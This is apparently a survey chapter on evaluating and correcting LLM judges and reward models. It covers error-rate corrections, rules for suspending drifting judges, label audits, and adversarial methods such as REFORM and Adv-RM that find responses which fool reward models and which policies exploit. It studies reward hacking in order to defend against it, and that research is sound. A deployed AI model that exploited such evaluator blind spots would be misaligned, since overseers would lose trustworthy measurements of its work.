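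An answer key isn't always available, and it can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge a reference answer raised the average of its two rates from 64.5% to 91.9% on questions with one right answer. On summaries, a reference made the judge slightly more likely to fault correct sentences, though the effect depended on how the researchers scored it.

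### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If people have measured both of a judge's rates, a developer can correct the score that the judge gives to a system. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, $q_0$ the share of incorrect outputs that it catches, and $\theta$ the system's true accuracy. The judge's pass rate $p$ then consists of correct outputs that it passes and incorrect ones that it misses:

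$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Choi and colleagues used this formula for audits, in different notation. Suppose a judge with the typical rates from Singapore, $q_1=0.96$ and $q_0=0.25$, passes 90% of a new model's outputs. The model's true accuracy is then 0.15/0.21, or 71%.

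That estimate depends heavily on $q_0$. It falls to 0.10/0.16, or 63%, if the judge catches 20% of the incorrect outputs, and rises to 0.20/0.26, or 77%, if the judge catches 30%. Measuring $q_0$ to within five points takes about 290 incorrect outputs. In the Singapore data, where fewer than 8% of the comments were invalid, people would have to label about 3,800 comments to find that many.

The instability comes from the denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, which statisticians call Youden's index, or $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate. The typical Singapore judge has a $J$ of 0.21. It passes 75% of a system's outputs if they are all wrong and 96% if they are all right, so the pass rate rises by only 21 points as accuracy goes from 0% to 100%.

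Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that a judge multiplies the difference between two systems by $J$. With a $J$ of 0.21, systems that are 10 points apart look 2.1 points apart. They therefore recommend choosing judges by $J$, or by balanced accuracy, the average of $q_0$ and $q_1$, which ranks judges identically. In their simulations, this method picked the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. By this standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best judge in the first table, with a $J$ of 0.37, and the rule that passes everything scores 0. $J$ treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so it needs adjusting if passing a bad output is much worse than rejecting a good one.

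Choi and colleagues found that few judges reduce the number of human labels needed, compared with grading a sample of the system's outputs directly. The variance formula in Lee and colleagues implies that a judge equally good at passing correct outputs and catching incorrect ones must have a $J$ of at least 0.71 to save any labels, even with unlimited free verdicts. That means judging more than 85% of each kind correctly. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena saved labels, though GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval. At the Singapore rates, with 92.4% of outputs valid, using the judge would take about 16 times as many labels as direct grading.

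Jain and colleagues tried to spread the labeling work across judges by estimating the rates of all 14 together, using human labels for some of the models that wrote the feedback. With labels for five models, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points on average. They describe this as twice as good as the best vote, whose largest error was 2.8 points. That comparison favors the new method because it sets an average of six errors against the largest of six.

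The correction fixes only the average, so a pipeline that trains on individual verdicts or releases outputs one by one still accepts three quarters of the bad outputs.

### Distrusting a judge on some cases

The correction also assumes that the judge's rates are the same on the new system as on the labeled examples. One of the six systems that Han and colleagues tested answered by writing SQL database queries. Without the key, Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. Some of the wrong answers came from faults that a reader can't see in a fluent sentence, such as computing a mean where the question asked for a median.

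Opus put the SQL system's accuracy at 66.4%, and the truth was 52.6%. Correcting the score with the judge's average rates over all six systems would make it much worse:

$$\frac{0.664-0.111}{0.693-0.111}=0.95$$

The formula corrects for a strict judge, because the judge is usually strict, and so raises the score to 95%. Rates measured on SQL answers alone would have given the right figure. Lee and colleagues allow for this by correcting each type of case separately and then averaging, but someone has to suspect beforehand that SQL answers are different.

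The differences can be just as large between subjects. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.40 when it judged Gemma 3's mathematics answers and 0.09 when it judged its biology answers. The 95% interval for biology ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been doing no better than chance. Its $J$ for Qwen 2.5's biology answers was 0.38. Using one set of rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate one was better. The sensible response is to stop using Mistral Large for biology, or at least for Gemma 3's biology answers, and keep it for mathematics.

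How much to distrust a judge can also depend on its verdict. When a typical Singapore judge passes a comment, the odds that the comment is valid rise by a factor of only 0.96/0.75, or 1.28, so a pass provides almost no information. When it rejects one, the odds that the comment is invalid rise by a factor of 0.25/0.04, or 6.25. Applied to the 5,973 comments, these rates would produce about 334 rejections, of which about 113 would be right. Too few of the rejections would be right to justify deleting comments automatically, but a pipeline could ignore the passes and use the rejections, which are a good way to choose comments for human review. For Opus 5.5 on the solar-cell questions, passes were more informative than rejections, so a pipeline has to measure which verdict is more informative for each judge and task.

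### How much one confident error should count

Measuring rates takes hundreds of labels, and an operator may have to react to the first error an audit finds. How strongly to react depends on how confident the verdict was. Suppose that when a judge states 0.99 confidence, it is either calibrated and right 99% of the time, or overconfident and right 80% of the time. An error has a probability of 0.01 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, so seeing one multiplies the odds that the judge is overconfident by 20.

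Each correct verdict multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.808. Canceling one error therefore takes about 14 correct verdicts at the same confidence, because 0.808^14 is close to 1/20.

An error made at 0.6 confidence is only weak evidence against a judge. A calibrated judge would be wrong 40% of the time at that confidence, and a judge guessing between two answers would be wrong 50% of the time, so the error raises the odds that the judge is guessing by a factor of only 0.5/0.4, or 1.25.

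Suppose the operator initially put the chance of overconfidence at 10%, which made the expected accuracy at 0.99 97%. After one error, the chance of overconfidence rises to 69% and the expected accuracy falls to 86%. If a review costs $1 and an accepted error costs $20, Chow's rule requires 95% accuracy, so one error sends all verdicts stated at 0.99 to review. It then takes about ten correct verdicts to bring the expected accuracy back to 95%. These numbers depend on the starting belief, but 10% is generous to the judge given how badly calibrated many judges are.

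The factor of 20 applies only to errors found by a random audit, because even a calibrated judge makes a few errors, and a search or a complaint can turn up one of them.

The factor of 20 also depends on the reference labels being right. If 2% of them are wrong, independently of the judge, a calibrated judge will disagree with the label on about 3% of these verdicts and an overconfident one on about 21%, so the factor drops to about 7.

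### A rule for suspending a judge

Several errors make a stronger case for suspending the judge. If verdicts given with 0.95 confidence are right 95% of the time, ten audited verdicts will include three or more errors about 1% of the time and two or more about 9% of the time. Two errors are therefore too common to justify suspension.

But an operator who repeats the test will eventually see a false alarm. If the operator checks ten new verdicts every week and suspends the judge at three errors, a perfectly calibrated judge has about a 45% chance of being suspended at least once in a year. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a common version of this mistake, which is to repeat a significance test at the 5% level whenever a new result arrives. This procedure raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

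The odds calculation avoids this problem. The operator starts a running total at 1, then multiplies it by 20 for each audited error at 0.99 confidence and by 0.808 for each correct verdict at that level. For a calibrated judge, the expected total stays at 1, since 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.808 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the total then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the operator checks it, so suspending the judge at 100 limits the risk of a false alarm to 1%. If verdicts at that confidence level are right only 80% of the time, the total reaches 100 after about 13 audits on average.

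The operator can keep a separate total for each type of case and suspend the judge only on the types whose total reaches the limit, though each total has its own 1% risk. During a suspension, the judge can continue to produce verdicts that the pipeline records but doesn't use, so people can still audit them.

This simple version reacts slowly to a judge that gets worse after a good start. Fifty correct verdicts shrink the total to about 0.00002, and the judge must then make several errors to bring it back to 1. The total should therefore restart whenever the judge changes.

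### Rechecking after an update

A provider can change a judge without telling its users. To detect this, Li proposes a fixed set of examples with human labels, called anchors, which the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The examples and labels never change, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. The test checks for both more lenient and harsher scores, and limits false alarms in the same way as the running total. It detected an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed it to a change in the product. When a stricter prompt distorted the scores, the test correctly attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

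In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. They argue that the right response to a changed judge depends on how it changed. If all the scores move up or down together, adjusting the scale is enough. If the order of the proposals changes, only rescoring them will help. If the judge no longer distinguishes between proposals, the operator should not use it.

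In the last case, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Switching to it from version 3.1 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read a few would have noticed nothing wrong. It also still distinguished good work from bad when it reviewed code.

Zhang and Yang recommend running about 200 calls on trusted examples before a new version of a judge scores anything important. The examples should resemble ordinary cases. Gemma 4 looked clearly stricter than Gemma 3 on examples built for the test, but the difference on ordinary proposals was about a third as large and could have been due to chance.

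A newer version of a judge still needs the check. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. On the three datasets of paired responses, accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Because the anchors stay the same, they can't reveal problems with new kinds of cases, which *PromptOps* (2026) also counts as judge drift. Finding those problems takes fresh labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service in which people label about 300 items a week, including both items the judge approved and items it rejected, with extra weight on new parts of the catalog. If the judge's agreement with the majority label falls more than two standard deviations below that of the average human rater, the team revises the judge's instructions,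 has people review the new version, and keeps the old one as a fallback. The standard deviation measures how much the raters differ from one another, so the more they differ, the worse the judge can get before the rule takes effect.

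## Label audits: checking whether the judge or the answer key is wrong

The tests for suspending a judge count every disagreement with a reference label as the judge's error. But sometimes the label is wrong, and this becomes more likely as the judge's confidence rises. If the pipeline acts before anyone checks the label, it may suspend a good judge or retrain it on a wrong label.

### What experts found in the disputed labels

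In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B relabel 640 examples from four datasets. Each example pairs a source text with a second text and is labeled for whether the second is consistent with the first. They averaged the models' probabilities over four prompts per model and used the result as the group's confidence.

Two of the researchers then judged the examples where the models' verdict differed from the label. They worked separately, without seeing the verdict or the label, and discussed any disagreements afterwards.

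| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements in which the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

In one BEGIN example, the source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the second text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset's label was "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts agreed with the models.

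The models were right in about 84 of 182 disagreements, or 46%, but they were right in more than two thirds of those where their confidence was above 0.95. Automatically reversing all 182 labels would have fixed about 84 and broken about 98. Reversing only the labels where confidence was above 0.95 would have fixed at least two for each one it broke.

The corrected labels raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83%. They also moved DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on data from the same datasets, from second place to eighth among nine models.

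The error rates in the table are minimums. The experts did not check examples where the models agreed with the label, so they could not find errors that the models and the label shared.

Asking more people doesn't necessarily produce better labels. Nahum and colleagues also paid crowd workers to label 400 of the examples, with three workers on each, and the workers agreed with one another barely more often than they would have by chance. The experts initially agreed on only 75.7% of the cases they judged. After discussion, they agreed on 93.2%, mostly because one expert had noticed an inconsistency the other had missed.

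### Wrong labels on HaluEval, wrong verdicts on JudgeBench

Li and colleagues audited some of the labels they had used to compare JEV with GPT-6. From 990 cases, they took all 163 in which at least one of the two judges disagreed with the label, and added 20 controls in which both agreed. A team member judged these cases without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, and could use reference works, calculators and code but no AI assistant. Claude Fable 5.1 then judged the same cases in place of a planned second person. An author settled the 39 cases on which Claude and the team member disagreed.

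The next table shows which side the reviewers took.

| Dataset | Both judges against the label: label right | Judges right | Undecided | Judges against each other: JEV right | GPT-6 right | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 1 | 24 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| JudgeBench | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 57 | 11 |
| RewardBench | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 17 | 7 |

On HaluEval, both judges disagreed with the label on 26 answers, and the label was wrong in 24 of those cases. In 23 of the 24, the answer was labelled hallucinated even though the supplied evidence supported it. Correcting the labels raised JEV's accuracy on the 240 audited answers from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, which moved GPT-6 from slightly behind JEV to ahead of it.

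On JudgeBench, the labels were mostly correct and JEV was wrong. The labels agreed with GPT-6 in 60 of the 69 cases where the two judges disagreed. Reviewers confirmed the label in 56 of those 60 cases and could not decide the other four. When both judges disagreed with the label, the reviewers usually could not decide which was right, most often because both responses were acceptable. It is better to treat such cases as ties than as errors by the judges or in the label.

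When two judges agreed on an answer that contradicted the label, the label was wrong on HaluEval, but on JudgeBench the question was usually unclear, so an audit is needed to distinguish wrong labels from unclear questions.

This audit has limits. The human reviewers belonged to the research team, and Claude agreed with the team member only 58% of the time on RewardBench, where many choices are matters of taste. The reviewers contradicted none of the 20 control labels, but by the formula for random audits, 20 checks without an error rule out only error rates above about 14%.

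The audit replaced 28 of the 240 HaluEval labels, or 11.7%. If label errors are that common and unrelated to the judge's errors, a disagreement at 0.99 confidence only about doubles the odds that the judge is overconfident. With error-free labels, it would multiply those odds by 20.

### When the raters disagree with one another

In some cases no single label is right. Rao and Callison-Burch had scores from several human raters for six of their seven rating panels. On those six panels, the raters had given different scores in 62 of the 72 cases where JEV was most confidently wrong. Raters often differ by a level on such scales, so this doesn't prove that disagreement caused those errors, and disagreement can't explain the other ten.

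A label can depend on a rounding rule. If two raters give an essay 3 and 4, the average is 3.5, and rounding halves up makes the label 4. A judge that answers 3 then counts as wrong, even though it agrees with one of the raters. Before rounding, 46.8% of the labels for learners' essays lay exactly halfway between two levels. Perplexity's Decider scored the learners' essays an average of 0.46 levels below the labels when halves were rounded up, but its average almost exactly matched theirs when halves were rounded down.

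A pipeline can avoid this problem by keeping all the raters' scores. If half the raters chose 3 and half chose 4, a judge that is 99% confident in either score is overconfident.

Adding raters can't fix labels that measure the wrong thing. On one panel of long answers to questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched the label 68.1% of the time, almost as often as JEV, which read the answers and matched it 68.7% of the time.

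### Reversing the labels that reward models reject

Training sets often have too many labels for people to check, so some methods let models correct them. Nahum and colleagues removed or reversed the labels that their group of large models most confidently disagreed with, then trained small models on the resulting data. This improved performance by up to 4%, and reversal worked better than removal when the large models were highly confident. Doing the same to randomly chosen labels did not help. But the test somewhat favored the method, because experts had corrected test labels only where the same large models disagreed with them.

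Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, applied the idea to preference data, in which people choose the better of two responses. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, then averaged the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\bigl[r_m(\text{chosen})-r_m(\text{rejected})\bigr]$$

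For about a quarter of the training pairs, the reward models on average scored the response that people had rejected higher, even though they had trained on those labels. This can happen when most labels follow a consistent pattern and the wrong ones are scattered exceptions to it. If the labels share a systematic mistake, the models will learn that mistake and may contradict correct labels.

On a separate validation set, GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the labels in the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54.4% in pairs with averages near zero, and 95.6% in the 500 pairs with the highest averages.

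Next, the researchers trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest averages did worse than chance, and reversing the labels in those tenths improved the results. The models trained on the next two tenths performed at about chance. Reversing those labels would be pointless, since GPT-4 agreed with slightly more than half of the original labels near zero.

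Whether correction helped depends on which labels you trust. Reward models trained without correction scored higher on the original validation labels, but the corrected models did better overall once the comparison included labels from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected models had overfitted to wrong labels. This is plausible because crowd workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of such data. But the conclusion relies on GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo also judged the chatbots trained with these reward models.

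### PLC-DPO: estimating which labels are reversed

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, correct labels while the policy is training. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, it calculates a margin:

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right]$$

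Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $y_w$ is the response labeled better, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The margin is large when training has raised the probability of $y_w$ much more than that of $y_l$.

PLC-DPO converts the margin into $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below the recent average. It then divides each pair's weight among three possibilities, namely that the label is right ("clean"), that it is reversed ("flip"), or that neither response is clearly better ("tie"):

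$$q_{\mathrm{clean}}\propto \pi^0_{\mathrm{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_{\mathrm{dir}}},\qquad q_{\mathrm{flip}}\propto \pi^0_{\mathrm{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau_{\mathrm{dir}}},\qquad q_{\mathrm{tie}}\propto \pi^0_{\mathrm{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_{\mathrm{tie}}}$$

The $\pi^0$ terms are starting weights, and the two $\tau$ constants control how quickly the weights respond to the margin. With equal starting weights and the paper's main settings ($\tau_{\mathrm{dir}}=0.55$ and $\tau_{\mathrm{tie}}=1.15$), a margin one standard deviation below average gives weights of 0.91 for "flip", 0.06 for "tie" and 0.02 for "clean". The policy then learns mostly from the reversed label. Because the scale is relative, some pairs will fall well below average even if every label is right. Cho and colleagues therefore describe the weights as training signals, not calibrated probabilities.

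In one test, the researchers reversed 20% of the labels. The average flip weight was 0.473 on those pairs and 0.197 on the rest, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.731. In a set of 1,000 pairs, the flip weights would total about 95 on the 200 reversed pairs and about 158 on the other 800. Most of the correction therefore falls on labels the researchers had not reversed. Some of those were probably already wrong, since an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a held-out set of unaltered pairs.

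The method did much worse on what the paper calls hard pairs. When the researchers reversed 5% of the labels in this test, AUROC was 0.293, far below chance. The reversed pairs had an average flip weight of 0.074, compared with 0.275 for the others, so PLC-DPO treated the wrong labels as more reliable than the rest. AUROC rose to 0.592 when they reversed 30%. The paper emphasizes this rise, but a developer with only a few wrong labels would be closer to the 5% case.

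PLC-DPO still produced better policies on average. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, its responses beat those of ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. The same Skywork reward model that served as the independent check on the labels also judged these comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also preferred PLC-DPO to DPO on a smaller sample, but on AlpacaEval 2 it rated a rival method, ROPO, almost as highly (56.5%, against 56.75% for PLC-DPO).

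### How correction can make a blind spot permanent

In PLC-DPO, the policy's own preferences determine which labels to reverse, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. To reduce this risk, the method starts with ordinary DPO, phases in corrections gradually, and applies them more strongly when one of the three weights dominates. In an experiment with a small model, removing these precautions cut the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 48.9%, which is worse than making no corrections. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the precautions can't remove errors the policy shares with its frozen copy. Because the method gives more weight to confident corrections, it also gives more weight to corrections that are confidently wrong.

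Suppose a training set has 1,000 pairs. In 100 of them, the worse response is longer and the judge prefers it with high confidence. The judge is right on the other 900. If 90% of the labels in each group are right, changing every label to match the judge fixes 90 labels among the 900 and breaks 90 among the 100.

There are still 100 wrong labels, but they are now all on examples the judge gets wrong. The judge appears to be 100% accurate when measured against the corrected labels, although its true accuracy is 90%. If the developer retrains the judge on these labels, no example remains to teach it that a longer response can be worse.

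### Settling a dispute before using it

To find out whether the judge or the label is wrong, reviewers need to work without seeing either answer. Mixing in cases where the judge and the label agree, as Li and colleagues did, keeps reviewers from assuming that every label is suspect. It also gives them some chance of finding errors that the judge and the label share.

Having several competent people review a case can show whether it has one right answer. Reviewers should be able to answer "both acceptable" or "cannot tell", because forcing them to choose makes an unclear question look like an error in the label or by the judge.

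Reviewers can share a judge's mistake, as every annotator did in the Nikola Tesla example, so they also need a source of truth that doesn't depend on opinion. In the JudgeBench disputes over reasoning, code and mathematics, where a reviewer can often work out the answer, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 43, sided with JEV on none, and could not decide four. They could not decide seven of the 22 disputes over knowledge questions. Another AI judge is a poor substitute, because other judges often repeated JEV's most confident errors.

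If the label is wrong, the pipeline should correct it and not count the case against the judge. If the judge is wrong, the audit has confirmed a confident error, and the case is useful for retraining. Unresolved cases should stay out of both the judge's score and its training data.

When there are too many proposed corrections to review them all, people can check a random sample from each kind of case before the pipeline applies any corrections. In the example of 1,000 pairs, half of the 180 proposed corrections are right, so a random sample of all 180 would suggest a mediocre judge. A sample of ten corrections from the pairs with a long, bad response would show that all ten were wrong.

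## REFORM and its predecessors: retraining an evaluator on its confident errors

Once reviewers have confirmed a confident error, a developer can use it to retrain the evaluator. Random audits find few of these errors when they are rare, so researchers have looked for ways to find them deliberately.

### Paying people to find what a model gets wrong

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described a game for testing classifiers that kept advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. If a classifier is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of other pages, someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed.

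The researchers instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to submit pages that the classifier would misclassify, and trusted reviewers labeled the submissions. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. The final version set a separate task for each kind of error and showed workers the classifier's verdict immediately. It also paid a bonus of up to 50 cents that rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake.

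Players beat the hate-speech classifier with 27% of their submissions and the adult-content classifier with just over 25%. When the researchers instead sampled equal numbers of pages from each confidence band, they found error rates of 9% and 16%, respectively. About a quarter of the errors that players found were offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence, while the sampled errors were mostly near misses.

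The errors the players found also followed patterns. A new model trained on some of them classified the rest well, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. But models trained on these errors did poorly on the sampled ones, and vice versa, so a developer who used only one method would have missed much of what the other found.

### Spending a labeling budget where errors cluster

Players have to think of places to look, whereas the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues asks people only to label cases that an algorithm chooses. The algorithm starts with the cases that a model has put in one class with confidence above 0.65, and groups those with similar features and confidence.

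The algorithm then treats the groups as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It labels one case from each group, and after that picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar u_i+b_i.$$

Here $\bar u_i$ is the group's average payoff so far, where finding an error adds 1 and each label subtracts a small amount. The bonus $b_i$ is larger for groups with few labels, so the search doesn't abandon a group after one unlucky draw. Old results count for less as a group's unchecked cases run out. For example, a label made when the group had 80 unchecked cases counts half as much once 40 remain.

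The researchers tested this on photographs, using a classifier that, like the one in their white-dog example, had seen only black dogs in training. Limited to 20% of the confident cases, the search repeatedly chose from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and chose few of the white cats. It did better than choosing cases at random, by lowest confidence, or by least similarity to the training data.

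The method works only if the available features distinguish the clusters of errors. The threshold of 0.65 is also low, so a pipeline with a threshold of 0.9 would send some of these "confident" errors to review. The search can find only errors on cases in the collection. If the collection contains no white dogs, the search won't find that the classifier labels them as cats.

### How REFORM writes its own failures

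*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, a method that generates new cases instead. REFORM corrects a reward model trained on pairs of responses, one labeled better than the other. The model can fail by scoring a bad response high or a good response low, and REFORM searches for both kinds of error.

To find bad responses with high scores, the researchers reverse the preference labels and train a policy on them, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each position in the text, this policy proposes its five most likely next tokens. The search picks the token $w$ that maximizes

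$$r(x,y_{<i},w)+\alpha\log\pi^-(w\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi^-$ is the badly behaved policy. The second term keeps the text readable, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Repeating this step builds a whole response that should be bad but that the reward model likes.

For good responses with low scores, the search uses a normal policy and picks tokens that lower the reward. (The paper's formula for this case adds the readability term where it should subtract it, which would favor unlikely tokens.)

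In one example, where the prompt asks how to steal personal data, the two original answers scored 3.4 and 2.8, while a version full of misspellings scored 6.0. In another, a garbled refusal to help with a cyberattack scored −1.2, while the worse of the two original answers, which explained how to carry out the attack, scored 2.1. Random edits and prompts to a large model could also find overrated bad responses, but rarely found underrated good ones.

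REFORM starts from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly by the widest margins. Earlier work had found that such pairs influence training the most. A variant of one of these pairs counts as a failure if it reverses the ranking, for example if a new bad response outscores the original good one. REFORM adds each failure to the training data with the correct label and trains a new reward model from scratch on the combined data.

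This added about 10% to Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, taking it from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, with two new pairs for each pair the search started from. The search didn't always succeed, so the published total may be a maximum, or the training data may have included some variants that never fooled the model.

### What REFORM gained and what it cost

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the new model on good responses that Llama 3 70B had made wordier, more repetitive, misspelled or partly capitalized. On average, these changes reduced its accuracy less than that of an ordinary reward model. REFORM also held up better than RRM, a rival method that used about seven times as much training data, but it did slightly worse on capitalization.

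Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful requests. With 512 test pairs per dataset, those drops are three and nine pairs, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini rated responses from policies trained with the new reward model about as readable as before and slightly less harmful.

The researchers also tried a method that takes less compute, training the existing reward model further on the failures alone. Its accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 51.5%, barely better than chance. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised accuracy only to 52.3%. A developer who has collected confident errors should therefore mix them with the original data.

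REFORM also assumes that the badly behaved policy writes bad responses and the normal policy writes good ones. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini and GPT-4 check samples, but trained on the variants without human labels. If the search finds a good response and labels it bad, retraining will teach the reward model a new mistake.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, make a similar assumption. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that seeks out responses the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. As long as the target's score $R_1$ is above average for the prompt, the policy earns

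$$R_1-\lambda R_2,$$

where $R_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. The policy fooled leading reward models more than 80% of the time, sometimes with responses that had no punctuation or had random text in the middle.

The researchers added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as bad examples and retrained from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies could then train against the new reward model for three times as many steps before they began to exploit its errors.

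But Adv-RM searches for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it tends to miss errors that both models share. With $\lambda=1.5$, a response that scores 2 on the target model and −2 on the other gets a reward of 5, while one that scores 2 on both gets −1. The search therefore avoids the second response even if it is terrible.

### Hard negatives for checking reasoning steps

A hard negative is a training example of a bad output that an evaluator tends to rate as good. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method that makes hard negatives without any search. PRISM is for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

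One such model, Qwen-PRM-7B, passed 69.3% of the wrong steps on the PRMBench test and rejected only 4.3% of the right ones. The training data may be part of the cause. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset, 73.1% of the steps are right but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong.

PRISM takes a later step from a solution and presents it as a wrong next step. In solving a quadratic equation, for example, the final root may be correct, but it doesn't follow directly from the first line. This method raised the number of training pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without new human labels. It may also penalize legitimate shortcuts, such as a good mathematician skipping a line.

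Before training, PRISM discards every pair in which the current model scores the wrong step above the right one, on the grounds that such pairs are too hard to learn from reliably. REFORM instead keeps only the cases that reverse the ranking. Discarding these cases makes some sense when the labels come from a rule that can be wrong, but it also removes the model's worst errors from the training data.

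PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that the model passed from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of right steps that it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Youden's $J$ rose from 0.26 to 0.40, so the model got better at telling right steps from wrong ones. Training on the extra data with the usual loss, which scores each step separately, lowered the pass rate for wrong steps only to 67.0%. The larger drop required a loss that compares the two steps in each pair.

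Agrawal and colleagues argue that passing bad outputs does more harm than rejecting good ones. Suppose a policy writes many answers, and a checker picks one at random from those it passes. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $\alpha$ the chance that the checker passes a wrong one, and $\beta$ the chance that it rejects a right one. With enough answers to choose from, the chance of picking a right one is

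$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, this probability is 1 whatever $\beta$ is, so rejecting right answers only means generating more answers. But PRISM still passes many wrong steps, so $\beta$ matters too. Suppose 30% of answers are right and a checker of whole answers has the same error rates as these step checkers. The chance of picking a right answer then rises from 37% to 44% with PRISM, but it would have reached 47% if $\beta$ had stayed at 4.3%.

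The improved checker also helped when it supplied the reward for training a small policy. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 31.2% to 42.5%. Five harder tests showed two gains, two slight losses and a tie at zero.

### Should training weight confident errors more?

Most training already gives more weight to confident errors. To see why, suppose an evaluator gives a bad output a probability $p$ of being good. It computes a raw score $z$, called a logit, and converts it to $p$ with $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ determines how strongly this example changes the evaluator.

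Log loss for the bad output is $-\ln(1-p)$, and the Brier score is $p^2$. Since $dp/dz=p(1-p)$, the gradients are

$$\frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p)=p \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2p\cdot p(1-p)=2p^2(1-p).$$

When $p$ is close to 1, a small change in $z$ hardly changes $p$. Log loss is steep enough there to cancel this effect, but the Brier score isn't. The Brier score therefore penalizes a confident error heavily but produces almost no gradient to correct it.

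Two other losses deliberately change how much each example counts. Focal loss multiplies log loss by $p^\gamma$, often with $\gamma=2$, which gives very little weight to outputs the evaluator already judges correctly. Absolute error, one of several losses designed for noisy labels, equals $p$ and has a gradient of $p(1-p)$.

| Loss for a bad output | Gradient at $p=0.1$ | At $p=0.6$ | At $p=0.99$ |
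|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | 0.003 | 0.48 | 1.06 |
| Log loss | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
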